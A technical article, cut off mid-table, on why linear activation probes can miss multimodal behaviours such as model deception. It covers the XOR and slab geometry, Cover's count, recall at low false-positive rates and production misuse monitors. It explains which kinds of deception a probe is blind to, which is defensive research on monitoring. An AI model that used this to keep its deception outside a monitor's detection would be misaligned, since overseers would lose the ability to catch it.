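# Limits of linear probes for detecting multimodal behaviours in model activations

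## Linear probes, and what it means for a behaviour to be multimodal

A linear probe is a small classifier applied to the internal state of a neural network. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and gives a positive result if the sum passes a threshold. Researchers have built such probes to tell whether a statement is true, whether a request is dangerous and whether a model is deceiving its user.

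An activation x with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A linear probe flags it when w·x + b > 0, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which divides the space into two half-spaces. The vector w is called the probe's direction and is perpendicular to the hyperplane. Training can change the hyperplane's angle and position, but the boundary is always a single flat hyperplane.

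A linear probe's single flat boundary suits a behaviour whose activations cluster together. Some of the behaviours people most want to detect may instead have activations concentrated in several separate regions, called modes. A behaviour is multimodal if its activations form two or more modes. The term comes from statistics, where a multimodal distribution has several peaks, and does not refer here to models that handle both text and images.

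Deception may be multimodal. A model might lie because a user is pressing it for an answer, conceal a fact by leaving it out, or exaggerate how well it did a task. These all count as deception, but the computations behind them may have little in common. Their activations may form three clusters with those of honest text in between, or they may form one cluster. Finding out requires measurement, and the result may differ between models or between layers of the same model.

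### How to make a linear probe

A developer usually trains a linear probe by fitting a logistic regression to the activations at one layer, using a labelled dataset. Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe this baseline in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Each step involves a choice that is easy to overlook, as a worked example shows.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write training examples. The first attempts relied on telltale words, so they changed how they generated the data and removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort by terms like "minor" or "trivial". Otherwise the probe might have learned vocabulary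 rather than stakes. They ran the text through Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. They used layer 31 of 80, chosen by cross-validation, which means training on one part of the data and scoring on the rest.

A text of T tokens yields T activations, x₁ to x_T, while the label belongs to the text as a whole. Pooling turns the many into one. The simplest way is to take the mean:

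x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

With a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then scores the result, or scores every token and then averages the scores. Long inputs are a problem for either version, because one dangerous sentence in fifty harmless pages barely moves the average. For this reason Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried an exponential moving average. They scored each token separately, s_t = σ(w·x_t), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then they computed a running value

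E_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·E_{t−1}, starting from E₀ = 0,

and took the highest value that E_t reached anywhere in the prompt. A short burst of suspicious tokens now suffices.

In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, the probe with mean pooling did worse than the smallest dedicated language-model classifier they tried, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the model being guarded. The moving-average probe's performance fell between those of classifiers using 2% and 9%. Both probes were trained the same way and differed only in how they combined token scores at test time. A weak result from a linear probe can therefore come from the pooling rather than from where the modes lie. The best pooling method also depends on the task. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments on high-stakes conversations, mean pooling was among the strongest options and reading only the last token was consistently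 poor, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on nearly all of it.

Next comes the direction. Logistic regression models the probability that a pooled activation x belongs to the positive class as

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training searches for the w and b that make the true labels most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log p(x) over positive examples and −log(1 − p(x)) over negative ones, so confident mistakes add the most to the total.

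A mass-mean probe needs no search at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compute the average activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and of the negative examples, μ⁻, and use the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with the score θ·x.

When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the probe's score includes a correction and becomes θ·Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. The correction gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The result is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s.

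The two methods can disagree, and Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. If a hyperplane can separate the classes, logistic regression converges on the one with the widest margin, which tilts away from the truth direction to cancel out the unrelated feature. The difference in means does not tilt, because the unrelated feature varies equally in both classes and averages out. So logistic regression may classify the examples well and still mislead anyone who takes w as the direction that represents the concept. The gap in accuracy seems modest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a comparison on true and false statements in which logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (a classifier that maximises the margin directly) scored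 highest and mass-mean probes did reasonably well. A small neural network used as the probe did worse than logistic regression, so being able to learn a curved boundary did not help on that task.

The last step is to choose a threshold τ. Flagging every input with p(x) above τ is equivalent to flagging every input with w·x + b above ln(τ / (1 − τ)). Changing τ therefore shifts the hyperplane along w without changing its orientation, so no threshold can correct an orientation that is wrong for one mode.

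### Why anyone expects one direction to work

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many high-level concepts as directions in activation space, with an activation's position along a direction giving the strength of the concept. If a behaviour is represented this way, a single weight vector can detect it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the version for factual statements as a hyperplane that separates true statements from false ones, with the "truth direction" perpendicular to it.

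Marks and Tegmark offer some of the better evidence. They plotted activations from the LLaMA-2 models along the two axes of greatest variation, and true and false statements separated cleanly within each of their simple datasets. The direction of separation was less consistent across datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, though in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared one. Statements about which country a city is in separated along an axis roughly perpendicular to that of the same statements with "not" added, at least in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature gets mixed in, perhaps how closely two terms are associated. A close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China", correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. They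 also centred each dataset on its own mean before plotting, which removes any offsets between datasets that a single probe with a single threshold would have to handle.

Another reason to use linear probes does not depend on the hypothesis. A flexible probe can learn to solve the task by itself, and its success then reveals little about the network. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, formalise this worry. They show that two models with identical outputs can differ in their final-layer activations by an invertible affine map (a stretch, rotation or shear plus a shift), and they require that a family of probes stay the same under any such change of coordinates. Among families with a finite number of free parameters whose members can be added and scaled, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement, apart from the trivial probe that always outputs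 zero. Linear probes are the degree-1 case and the simplest of these, but the theorem equally supports degree-2 probes, whose boundaries can curve.

### Measuring a probe

Researchers most often report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall at 1% false positives also matters here. It is the share of positive examples the probe catches when the threshold is set so that 1% of negative examples trigger it.

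Two probes can have the same AUROC but detect very different shares of the positives at a low false positive rate. For example, one probe might rank 90% of the positives above every negative and the remaining 10% below every negative. Another might rank every positive above 90% of the negatives and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a 1% false positive rate the first detects 90% of the positives and the second detects none.

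For a monitor on live traffic, performance at low false positive rates matters most, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. McKenzie and colleagues report that at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tried, even though one of their probes had averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. If 100 exchanges in a million were dangerous, a probe with 43% recall at that setting would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 230 would be real. That is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, but not if it blocks the user.

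Recall at a single point is noisy because, with 1,000 harmless test examples, the threshold depends on about ten of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Neither that measure nor the other two will reveal a missing mode. The imaginary probe that catches nine positives in ten would get the same score whether the positives it missed were scattered at random or included every case of concealment.

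### Probes as safety monitors

A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate language model that processes every conversation, because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed while answering and adds little more than one weighted sum per token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

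Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a production design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version screened all traffic with a small language model and passed about a tenth of it to a larger one. Because the small model read everything, it used roughly 77% of the total compute. The new version replaces it with a linear probe and, as the second stage, combines a probe with a separate classifier. During training, the team smooths the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one unusual token cannot get a whole exchange flagged. On production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the first generation of the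 method, and used an eighth as much compute as the cascade without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the linear probe could do alone. The probe's gaps also matter more in this system, because anything that scores low at the first stage never reaches the second. If an entire mode of harmful requests falls on the wrong side of the hyperplane, the stronger classifier cannot correct the mistake.

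Since then, probes have spread to other kinds of misuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced new probes for cyber misuse with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes probes for prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as finding vulnerabilities. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the work informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini.

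OpenAI uses the broader term "activation classifiers". According to its GPT-5.6 system card, two of the models, Sol and Terra, run with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists detecting cyber abuse among their purposes. OpenAI also uses such classifiers internally. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they run at every sampled token during training and evaluation with tools, and pass suspicious cases to costlier automated investigators. OpenAI does not say in either post whether the classifiers are linear.

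Research on probes for deception is at an earlier stage. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) tested logistic-regression probes on a model that deceives in realistic scenarios. The probes worked fairly well, but some of their failures are hard to explain.

### Three reasons a probe can miss a mode

If a linear probe catches lies told under pressure but misses concealment, the cause may be that honest and deceptive activations are not linearly separable. When honest activations lie between the modes of deception, no hyperplane can put all the deception on one side and all the honesty on the other, and collecting more examples will not change that. The developer then needs a nonlinear boundary, several probes, or a layer where the two classes are easier to separate linearly.

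A thin margin is a less severe problem than inseparability, because a separating hyperplane still exists. But a single direction has to work for every mode, and the hyperplane passes so close to some of them that small changes in wording or context move examples across it. Such a probe can score very well on a test set that resembles the training set and still lose much of its recall in use.

Or the training data may have contained no concealment. Then the probe's behaviour on concealment depends on where the boundary happened to fall, and a curved boundary could have missed it just as easily. Fixing this may take little data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 examples from the setting where they meant to use them. All three causes produce the same low score on the same subtype, so it is easy to conclude that a model does not represent deception linearly when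 the training set merely left some of it out.

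## Which arrangements of regions one hyperplane can separate

A finite set of deceptive activations and a finite set of honest ones are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the deceptive activations on one side and all the honest ones on the other. This is possible if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not meet, regardless of how many modes each set has. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains all its points. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points. In any number of dimensions, it consists of all the weighted averages of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

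No linear probe can separate the positive and negative examples if their hulls overlap, because a linear probe's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If a point z belongs to both hulls, it is a weighted average of positive examples, so a separating probe would have to score it above zero. But z is also a weighted average of negative examples, so the same probe would have to score it below zero, which is a contradiction.

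Now suppose the hulls do not meet. Let p in the positive hull and n in the negative hull be a closest pair of points between the two. Let H be the hyperplane halfway between p and n, perpendicular to the line joining them. If some positive example were nearer to H than p is, or beyond H, a short step from p towards that example would stay inside the positive hull and end closer to n, contradicting the choice of p and n. So every positive example is on p's side of H, and by the same argument every negative example is on n's side.

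This hyperplane also has the widest possible margin, equal to half the distance between the hulls. The margin shrinks as the hulls get closer, and once they touch, no hyperplane can separate them. A linear program can test for separability without listing the faces of the hulls, which is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. It searches for a w and b that score every positive example at 1 or more and every negative one at −1 or less, and either finds such a pair or proves that none exists.

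A linear probe can therefore detect a behaviour that has several modes. If a hundred modes of deception all lie on one side of a hyperplane and the activations from honest text lie on the other, that hyperplane separates them. A linear probe can also fail when deception has only one mode, because honest activations may surround it.

### OR, slab and XOR

Suppose that lying under pressure shifts a model's activations by a distance r along one axis, while concealment and exaggeration shift them by the same distance along a second and third axis, and honest text stays near the origin. A probe with a weight of 1 on each axis gives every deceptive mode a score of r and honest text a score near 0, so a threshold of r/2 separates them. The probe effectively computes a logical OR, because any one of the shifts is enough to trigger it. The same construction works for k modes on k axes, but the distance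 from the hyperplane to each mode is r/(2√k), which shrinks as k grows.

The recipe fails if two of the modes shift activations in opposite directions along the same axis, because the activations for honest text then lie between the two modes, inside the convex hull of the deceptive activations.

Swapping the labels gives the slab layout, in which the positives lie between two groups of negatives. Researchers have found this layout in a trained network. For example, a model might bluff only when its confidence in an answer is moderate, admit ignorance when its confidence is low, and answer without bluffing when its confidence is high. The bluffs would then occupy a slab in the middle of the confidence axis. To catch them all, a probe would also have to flag every confident answer if its weight on confidence were positive, or every admission of ignorance if the weight were negative. One hyperplane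 therefore cannot separate the bluffs from the other responses, even though bluffing has only one mode.

How bad this looks in a test depends on the relative sizes of the two negative groups. If 90% of the negatives lie on the low side of the slab, a probe that scores by confidence has an AUROC of 0.90 but detects no positives at a 1% false positive rate.

In the XOR layout, the positives are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negatives are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Lying could produce this pattern when a model answers yes-or-no questions. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 if the model believes the answer is yes and −1 if it believes the answer is no, and the second is 1 if it says no and −1 if it says yes. The lies are then the two points where the coordinates are equal. Neither coordinate alone predicts lying, because half the points with a given belief are lies, and so are half the points with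 a given answer.

Adding the inequalities that a separating probe would have to satisfy shows that there is no such probe:

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0;

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to 2b < 0.

The convex hulls of the positives and the negatives are segments that cross at the origin. Adding a third coordinate equal to x₁·x₂ would make the classes linearly separable, because it is 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest answer. A linear probe that fails on an XOR at one layer will therefore succeed at a later layer if the network computes this product there and stores it along its own direction.

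### When both classes share a centre

Two classes are inseparable if no hyperplane separates them perfectly, though one may still separate them partially. If both classes are symmetric about the same centre c, meaning that reflecting either class through c leaves its distribution unchanged, a linear probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever direction it uses.

To prove this, let P be a random positive example, Q a random negative example, and D = w·P − w·Q the difference in their scores. Reflecting both points through c turns D into −D. The reflected points are as likely as the originals, so D is positive as often as it is negative. Counting ties as half, the positive example outscores the negative one half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5.

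The XOR layout has this symmetry, and so does a slab with equal groups of negatives on either side. A hyperplane can still classify three of the four XOR points correctly. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 flags (1, 1) and misses only (−1, −1), so it catches half the positives with no false positives, even though the score x₁ + x₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. Random scores would catch about 1% of the positives at a 1% false positive rate. If a probe has a chance-level AUROC but a recall well above 1% at that rate, it may be detecting one mode and ranking another below the negatives.

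Training a probe in the usual way is unlikely to find even that hyperplane. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have the same average activation. The mass-mean direction, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is then zero. Logistic regression also gives a weight vector of zero. At w = 0 and b = 0, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w is proportional to the difference between the class means, so it is zero. Because the cross-entropy is convex, this point is a minimum. The fitted probe therefore gives every input a probability of one half, although a hyperplane with 75% accuracy exists.

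Concentric circles show the same thing in practice. Prasanth and Sharma (2025), in *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)*, compared standard classifiers on 4,000 points, with one class on an inner circle and the other on an outer one. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.486, a linear support vector machine 0.542, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary 0.994. A line just outside the inner circle would have done better than either linear method, because it classifies the whole inner class and an arc of the outer one correctly. On two interlocking crescents, both linear methods scored 0.860, and the support vector machine with a curved boundary scored about 0.95. No line can separate the crescents cleanly, but a line can put most of each crescent on its own side, so a linear classifier can score fairly well even on classes it cannot separate.

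*cMoLLM at Scale* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy model of clustered data in which no single linear classifier can get its error below a certain level. A system that first routes each input by cluster can reach the lowest possible error.

### Adding modes without changing the geometry

The number of modes and their arrangement usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one makes a probe fail. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, separated the two effects in a simulation. The paper is about validation with small samples, mainly in brain imaging, but the design also applies to probes. He drew two equally common classes in a plane, each a mixture of Gaussian clusters, trained a logistic regression on 200 samples, and measured its error on 10,000 new points. He repeated this 60 times.

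In the linear layout, the main cluster of each class held 60% of its samples and lay at +1.5 or −1.5 on the first axis. Any other clusters were closer to the boundary but kept the overall left-to-right trend. In the alternating layout, the clusters were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2.2, with neighbours labelled oppositely. Gorriz counted clusters across both classes, so his two-cluster cases have one mode per class. Four alternating clusters form the XOR layout rotated by 45 degrees.

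| Clusters in total | Error, linear layout | Error, alternating layout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.492 |
| 6, 8 and 10 | about 0.20 | about 0.50 |

With two clusters, the alternating layout is easier to separate than the linear one because its clusters are farther apart. In the linear layout, going from two clusters to four roughly doubles the error because the added clusters are closer to the boundary and overlap it more. Adding clusters beyond four makes no difference. In the alternating layout, going from two clusters to four raises the probe's error from 3% to chance level. Gorriz concludes that multimodality alone does not destroy linear discriminability, and the results in the linear column support this.

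The 0.492 is specific to logistic regression, which finds no useful direction here because the means of the two alternating classes coincide. With Gorriz's radius and cluster width (a standard deviation of 1.2), a line that cuts off one positive cluster and misclassifies the other would have an error of about 0.37, which is poor but better than chance.

Collecting more data does not reveal the cause of a probe's error either, because the error can stay flat whether the geometry rules out a linear boundary or allows one but the data are noisy. With ten alternating clusters, Gorriz found an error close to 0.5 at every sample size from 50 to 5,000. With four clusters in a linear layout, the error also hardly changed over that range, from 0.229 to 0.220, because the clusters overlap however many samples one draws.

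An XOR layout can be harder to recognise when its modes are unequal in size. In another experiment, Gorriz built four versions of an XOR-like layout in which one mode of each class held between 58% and 68% of the samples. The imbalance pulls the class means apart, which gives logistic regression a linear signal again. With 50 samples, the average error was between about 0.36 and 0.39, depending on how he weighted the four versions. The classes follow a clear pattern, but the probe has learned which modes are common, so someone who saw only the error might conclude that the signal was weak.

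### More dimensions

All these pictures are flat, while a residual stream has thousands of dimensions. The extra room makes most arrangements of modes separable. Suppose a behaviour has k modes with centres c₁, …, c_k, and the centres are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The requirement that every centre have a score of 1,

w·c₁ = 1, w·c₂ = 1, …, w·c_k = 1,

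is a system of k equations in d unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution. If M is the matrix whose rows are the centres and **1** is a column of k ones, one solution is w = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹**1**. The scores need not all be equal. The centres of negative modes can join the list, with −1 on the right-hand side, and as long as the whole list is independent a solution still exists. Ten modes in 4,096 dimensions could then have any labels at all, and some probe would put each centre on the correct side. Getting the centres right does not settle what happens to the clouds of examples around them, because noise may carry many of those across the boundary.

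Independence is easy to take for granted in so many dimensions, but there is a systematic way for it to fail. In the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of contributions from separate features. Suppose belief contributes +u or −u and the spoken answer contributes +v or −v, on top of a fixed vector a. The four centres are

a + u + v and a − u − v for lies,

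a + u − v and a − u + v for honest answers.

Both pairs have the midpoint a, so their convex hulls meet there. The four centres form a parallelogram, which lies in a plane even in a 4,096-dimensional space. So if a network represents two features as independent directions and does no further computation on them, a linear probe can read each feature but not their XOR.

A small change to this arrangement is enough to make it separable. If the network also adds an amount ε of a new direction t to the activations of lies, and t is at right angles to u and v, the hulls no longer intersect and a probe along t separates the centres. But the hyperplane is only ε/2 from each hull, so when ε is small compared with the noise, this thin margin will look much like inseparability to a developer.

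### Cover's count

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling N points a hyperplane can reproduce. Each point can be positive or negative, so there are 2^N labellings in all. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, which for hyperplanes through the origin means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes this as a rather weak condition, and points drawn at random from a smooth distribution satisfy it with probability 1. The number of separable labellings, in the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives, is

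C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

Only N and d appear in the formula. Where the points lie makes no difference, provided they are in general position.

The proof adds one point at a time, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out the steps. Take a separable labelling of the first N points and add another point x. If one of the hyperplanes that realise the labelling can pass exactly through x, a slight tilt puts x on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise x is stuck on one side and the old labelling yields one. The requirement that the hyperplane pass through x is a single linear constraint on w, which uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings yield two. Therefore

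C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1),

and repeating the step from a single point leads to the formula.

A probe also has the constant b, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains that the number of separable labellings in d dimensions with a constant is therefore the number in d + 1 dimensions without one. For the four corners of a square, this gives C(4, 3) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are the XOR labelling and the same labelling with the classes swapped.

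The share of labellings that are separable is C(N, d) divided by 2^N, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N is at most d, this probability is 1, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads or tails comes up at most d − 1 times. Each is equally likely to be that one, so half of all labellings are separable. For an activation with 4,096 numbers, a common width in models of about eight billion parameters, half of all labellings are separable at 8,192 examples, or at 8,194 with the constant b.

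*Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that for large dimensions, the share of labellings a hyperplane can separate approaches a step function that drops from one to zero at twice as many points as dimensions. At d = 4,096, the drop is at 8,192 points. With 5% fewer points, only about two labellings in a million are inseparable, and with 5% more, only about five in a million are separable.

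The same formula covers curved boundaries, because a curved boundary in activation space is a flat one in a larger space of computed features. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) presents the theorem in this form, using the number of features instead of the number of original coordinates. For the degree-2 probes that Lee and Kondor's theorem also allows, 4,096 coordinates give about 8.4 million features, counting every square, every product of two coordinates, the coordinates themselves and a constant. Such a probe could reproduce half of all labellings of nearly 17 million points in general position. A perfect fit to a training set is therefore even weaker evidence for this kind of probe than for a linear one.

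Real activations may not be in general position. If they are not, fewer labellings are separable, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is harder to determine. If all the points lie in a subspace, Cover's formula applies with the subspace's dimension instead of d, so for activations confined to 500 dimensions, half of all labellings would be separable at about 1,000 examples. If the points are only close to a subspace, the full dimension d still applies, because Cover's theorem counts a labelling as separable even when the margin is far smaller than the noise.

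The count also weights every labelling equally, but a developer cares about only one. Even if nearly all labellings of a few modes are separable, that one may be an XOR, which no single hyperplane can separate.

### Why a perfect fit on a small training set proves little

If a training set has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, including random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke encountered this in *Probing the Probes* (2025), where they trained a separate linear probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, on activations from a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They trained each probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not, using logistic regression without regularisation, the penalty on large weights that usually discourages overfitting.

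All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training images. The activations had far more than 100 dimensions, so Cover's theorem predicts the same result for 148 random divisions of the images into two groups. On fresh images, half with the object and half without, the probes averaged 81% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the activations do carry linearly readable information about the objects, though only the results on fresh images are evidence of this.

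Even the 81% is weaker evidence that the probes detect the named concepts than it seems. For each object, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained a second probe without using any pictures of it. For horses, they collected 50 images that the ordinary horse probe had wrongly flagged and used those as the positive examples. These second probes averaged 74% at detecting the real objects. Their directions were also close to those of the ordinary probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones), compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Much of what an ordinary probe detects is therefore probably scenery that tends to accompany the object.

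A perfect fit also makes the choice of hyperplane somewhat arbitrary. If one hyperplane strictly separates the training set, so do infinitely many others. Without regularisation, the cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite w, because scaling up w always lowers it. The length of w is then meaningless, and the direction depends on the optimiser. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the hyperplane with the widest margin, whereas Adam can reach a quite different one.

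A small experiment can hide an XOR. If the four XOR modes lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with independent noise in every direction, a sample of 25 examples from each mode will be 100 linearly independent points. Some hyperplane will therefore classify them all correctly by fitting the noise. On new examples from the same modes, its AUROC will be 0.5, as it is for every linear score. A developer who checked only the training fit would conclude that the behaviour was linearly separable, even though its class means coincide.

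One quick check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it fits the shuffled labels just as well, the original fit is not evidence that it found a real pattern. Gorriz ran a version of this check on brain scans from 282 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, using one learned feature at a time. His upper estimates of the error ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 with the true diagnoses and averaged about 0.55, worse than guessing, with shuffled ones. The contrast is clear because a classifier trained on one feature from 282 people can fit very little noise.

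A perfect fit is less likely to be due to chance when the training set is larger. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that Cover's number, with the constant b included, is an upper limit for any set of points, even one not in general position. For 20,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can reproduce is practically zero. A linear probe that fits all 20,000 labels therefore reflects a real regularity, unless many of the examples are near-copies that share a label and so count as far fewer than 20,000. The regularity may still be a word that tends to accompany the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

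## What one direction loses when it must cover several regions

The OR layout is linearly separable for any number of modes, but the hyperplane passes closer to each mode as modes are added. Activations scatter around the centre of their mode, so a smaller margin means more missed examples. The figures below are calculated for an idealised layout, not measured in a language model.

Suppose a behaviour has K equally common modes, whose centres lie at distance r from the origin along K perpendicular axes. Negative examples are centred on the origin. Around every centre, activations have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The probe has a weight vector w of length 1, with weight w_k on axis k. Its scores then have mean 0 for negative examples and r·w_k for examples from mode k, with standard deviation σ in both cases. The separation of mode k, r·w_k/σ, determines how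 well the probe detects that mode.

Because w has length 1, the squares of its weights on the K axes add up to at most 1. The smallest of those weights therefore cannot exceed 1/√K, and it reaches that value only if all of them are equal. So the direction that does best by its worst-detected mode weights every axis equally, and it gives every mode a separation of

r / (σ√K).

A mass-mean probe finds this direction, because the average positive example lies at r/K on every axis. Logistic regression finds it too, because the layout is symmetric across the axes.

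A threshold 2.33σ above the negatives' average lets 1% of them through. Recall is then Φ(r/(σ√K) − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For the AUROC, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the textbook formula Φ(s/√2) for a separation of s. With r/σ = 6, the results are:

| Modes (K) | Separation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall of K separate probes |
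|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.75 | above 0.99 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.37 | above 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.20 | above 0.99 |

When the behaviour has four modes, the probe misses a quarter of the positives despite an AUROC of 0.98. With sixteen modes, it misses four in five positives, though its AUROC is still fairly high.

The last column shows results for one probe per axis, with an alarm whenever the highest of the K scores passes a threshold. Each extra probe adds false alarms, so the threshold must rise to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, from 2.33σ for one probe to about 3.23σ for sixteen. Each mode still lies 6σ out along its own axis, so recall stays at 99.7%. The shared direction does worse on the same activations because an example from one mode carries signal on only one axis, while its score adds up noise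 from all sixteen.

To keep recall at 99%, a single direction needs r to be at least 4.65σ√K, which is 18.6σ for K = 16 modes. Separate probes need an r of about 5.6σ.

At K = 16, a direction that covers only eight of the modes has higher average recall than one that weights all sixteen equally (21.4% compared with 20.4%). Its recall is 42% on the eight modes it covers and 1% on the other eight. A developer who tunes a probe for average recall at 1% false positives could therefore end up with one that misses nearly everything in half the modes.

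### Modes that share a component

Perpendicular modes have nothing in common relative to the negatives, which is probably too pessimistic for many behaviours. Suppose instead that the lines from the origin to any two centres have a cosine similarity of ρ. The best shared direction still points at the average of the centres, and the separation becomes

(r/σ) · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier result. Even a modest shared component prevents most of the loss in recall. With sixteen modes, raising ρ from 0 to 0.25 increases the separation from 1.5 to 3.27 and recall from 20% to 83%. At ρ = 0.25, the shared component alone keeps the separation at 3 or above, however many modes there are.

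A negative ρ reduces the separation further. At ρ = −1/(K − 1), the average of the modes coincides with the negatives, so the separation is zero. With two modes, this is the inseparable case in which the negatives lie between them.

The layout also assumes equal distances. If the distances differ, a direction can still separate every mode equally by putting more weight on the closer ones, but the closest mode then largely determines that separation. With three modes at 6σ and one at 2σ, the common separation is 1.73σ and recall is 28% on all four, compared with 75% when all four are at 6σ. Unequal noise matters less. If the noise is larger in some directions but has the same shape around every centre, rescaling the axes makes it equal, and the formulas hold for the rescaled distances and angles. However, modes that are perpendicular in the raw activations may not be perpendicular after rescaling.

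How much this matters in practice depends on r/σ. Ying and colleagues trained probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, and their estimates of the best achievable separation exceeded 20 for every task. At r/σ = 20, sixteen perpendicular modes would reduce the separation to 5 and leave recall above 99%. But they calculated the means and covariances behind each estimate from the same half of the dataset that they used to train its own probe. In thousands of dimensions, this probably makes the separation look larger than it would on new examples.

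### When one mode is rare

If 90% of the positives lie in one mode and 10% in another, with both modes 6σ from the negatives on perpendicular axes, the average positive lies 5.4σ along the common mode's axis and 0.6σ along the rare one's. The mass-mean direction is therefore almost parallel to the common axis. Along that direction, the rare mode is only 0.66σ from the negatives, and at a 1% false-positive rate the probe catches about 5% of the rare mode's examples. The overall AUROC is still about 0.97.

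A direction with equal weights catches about 97% of both modes. Two other standard ways of fitting a probe come close to it:

| Direction | Recall, common mode | Recall, rare mode | Overall AUROC |
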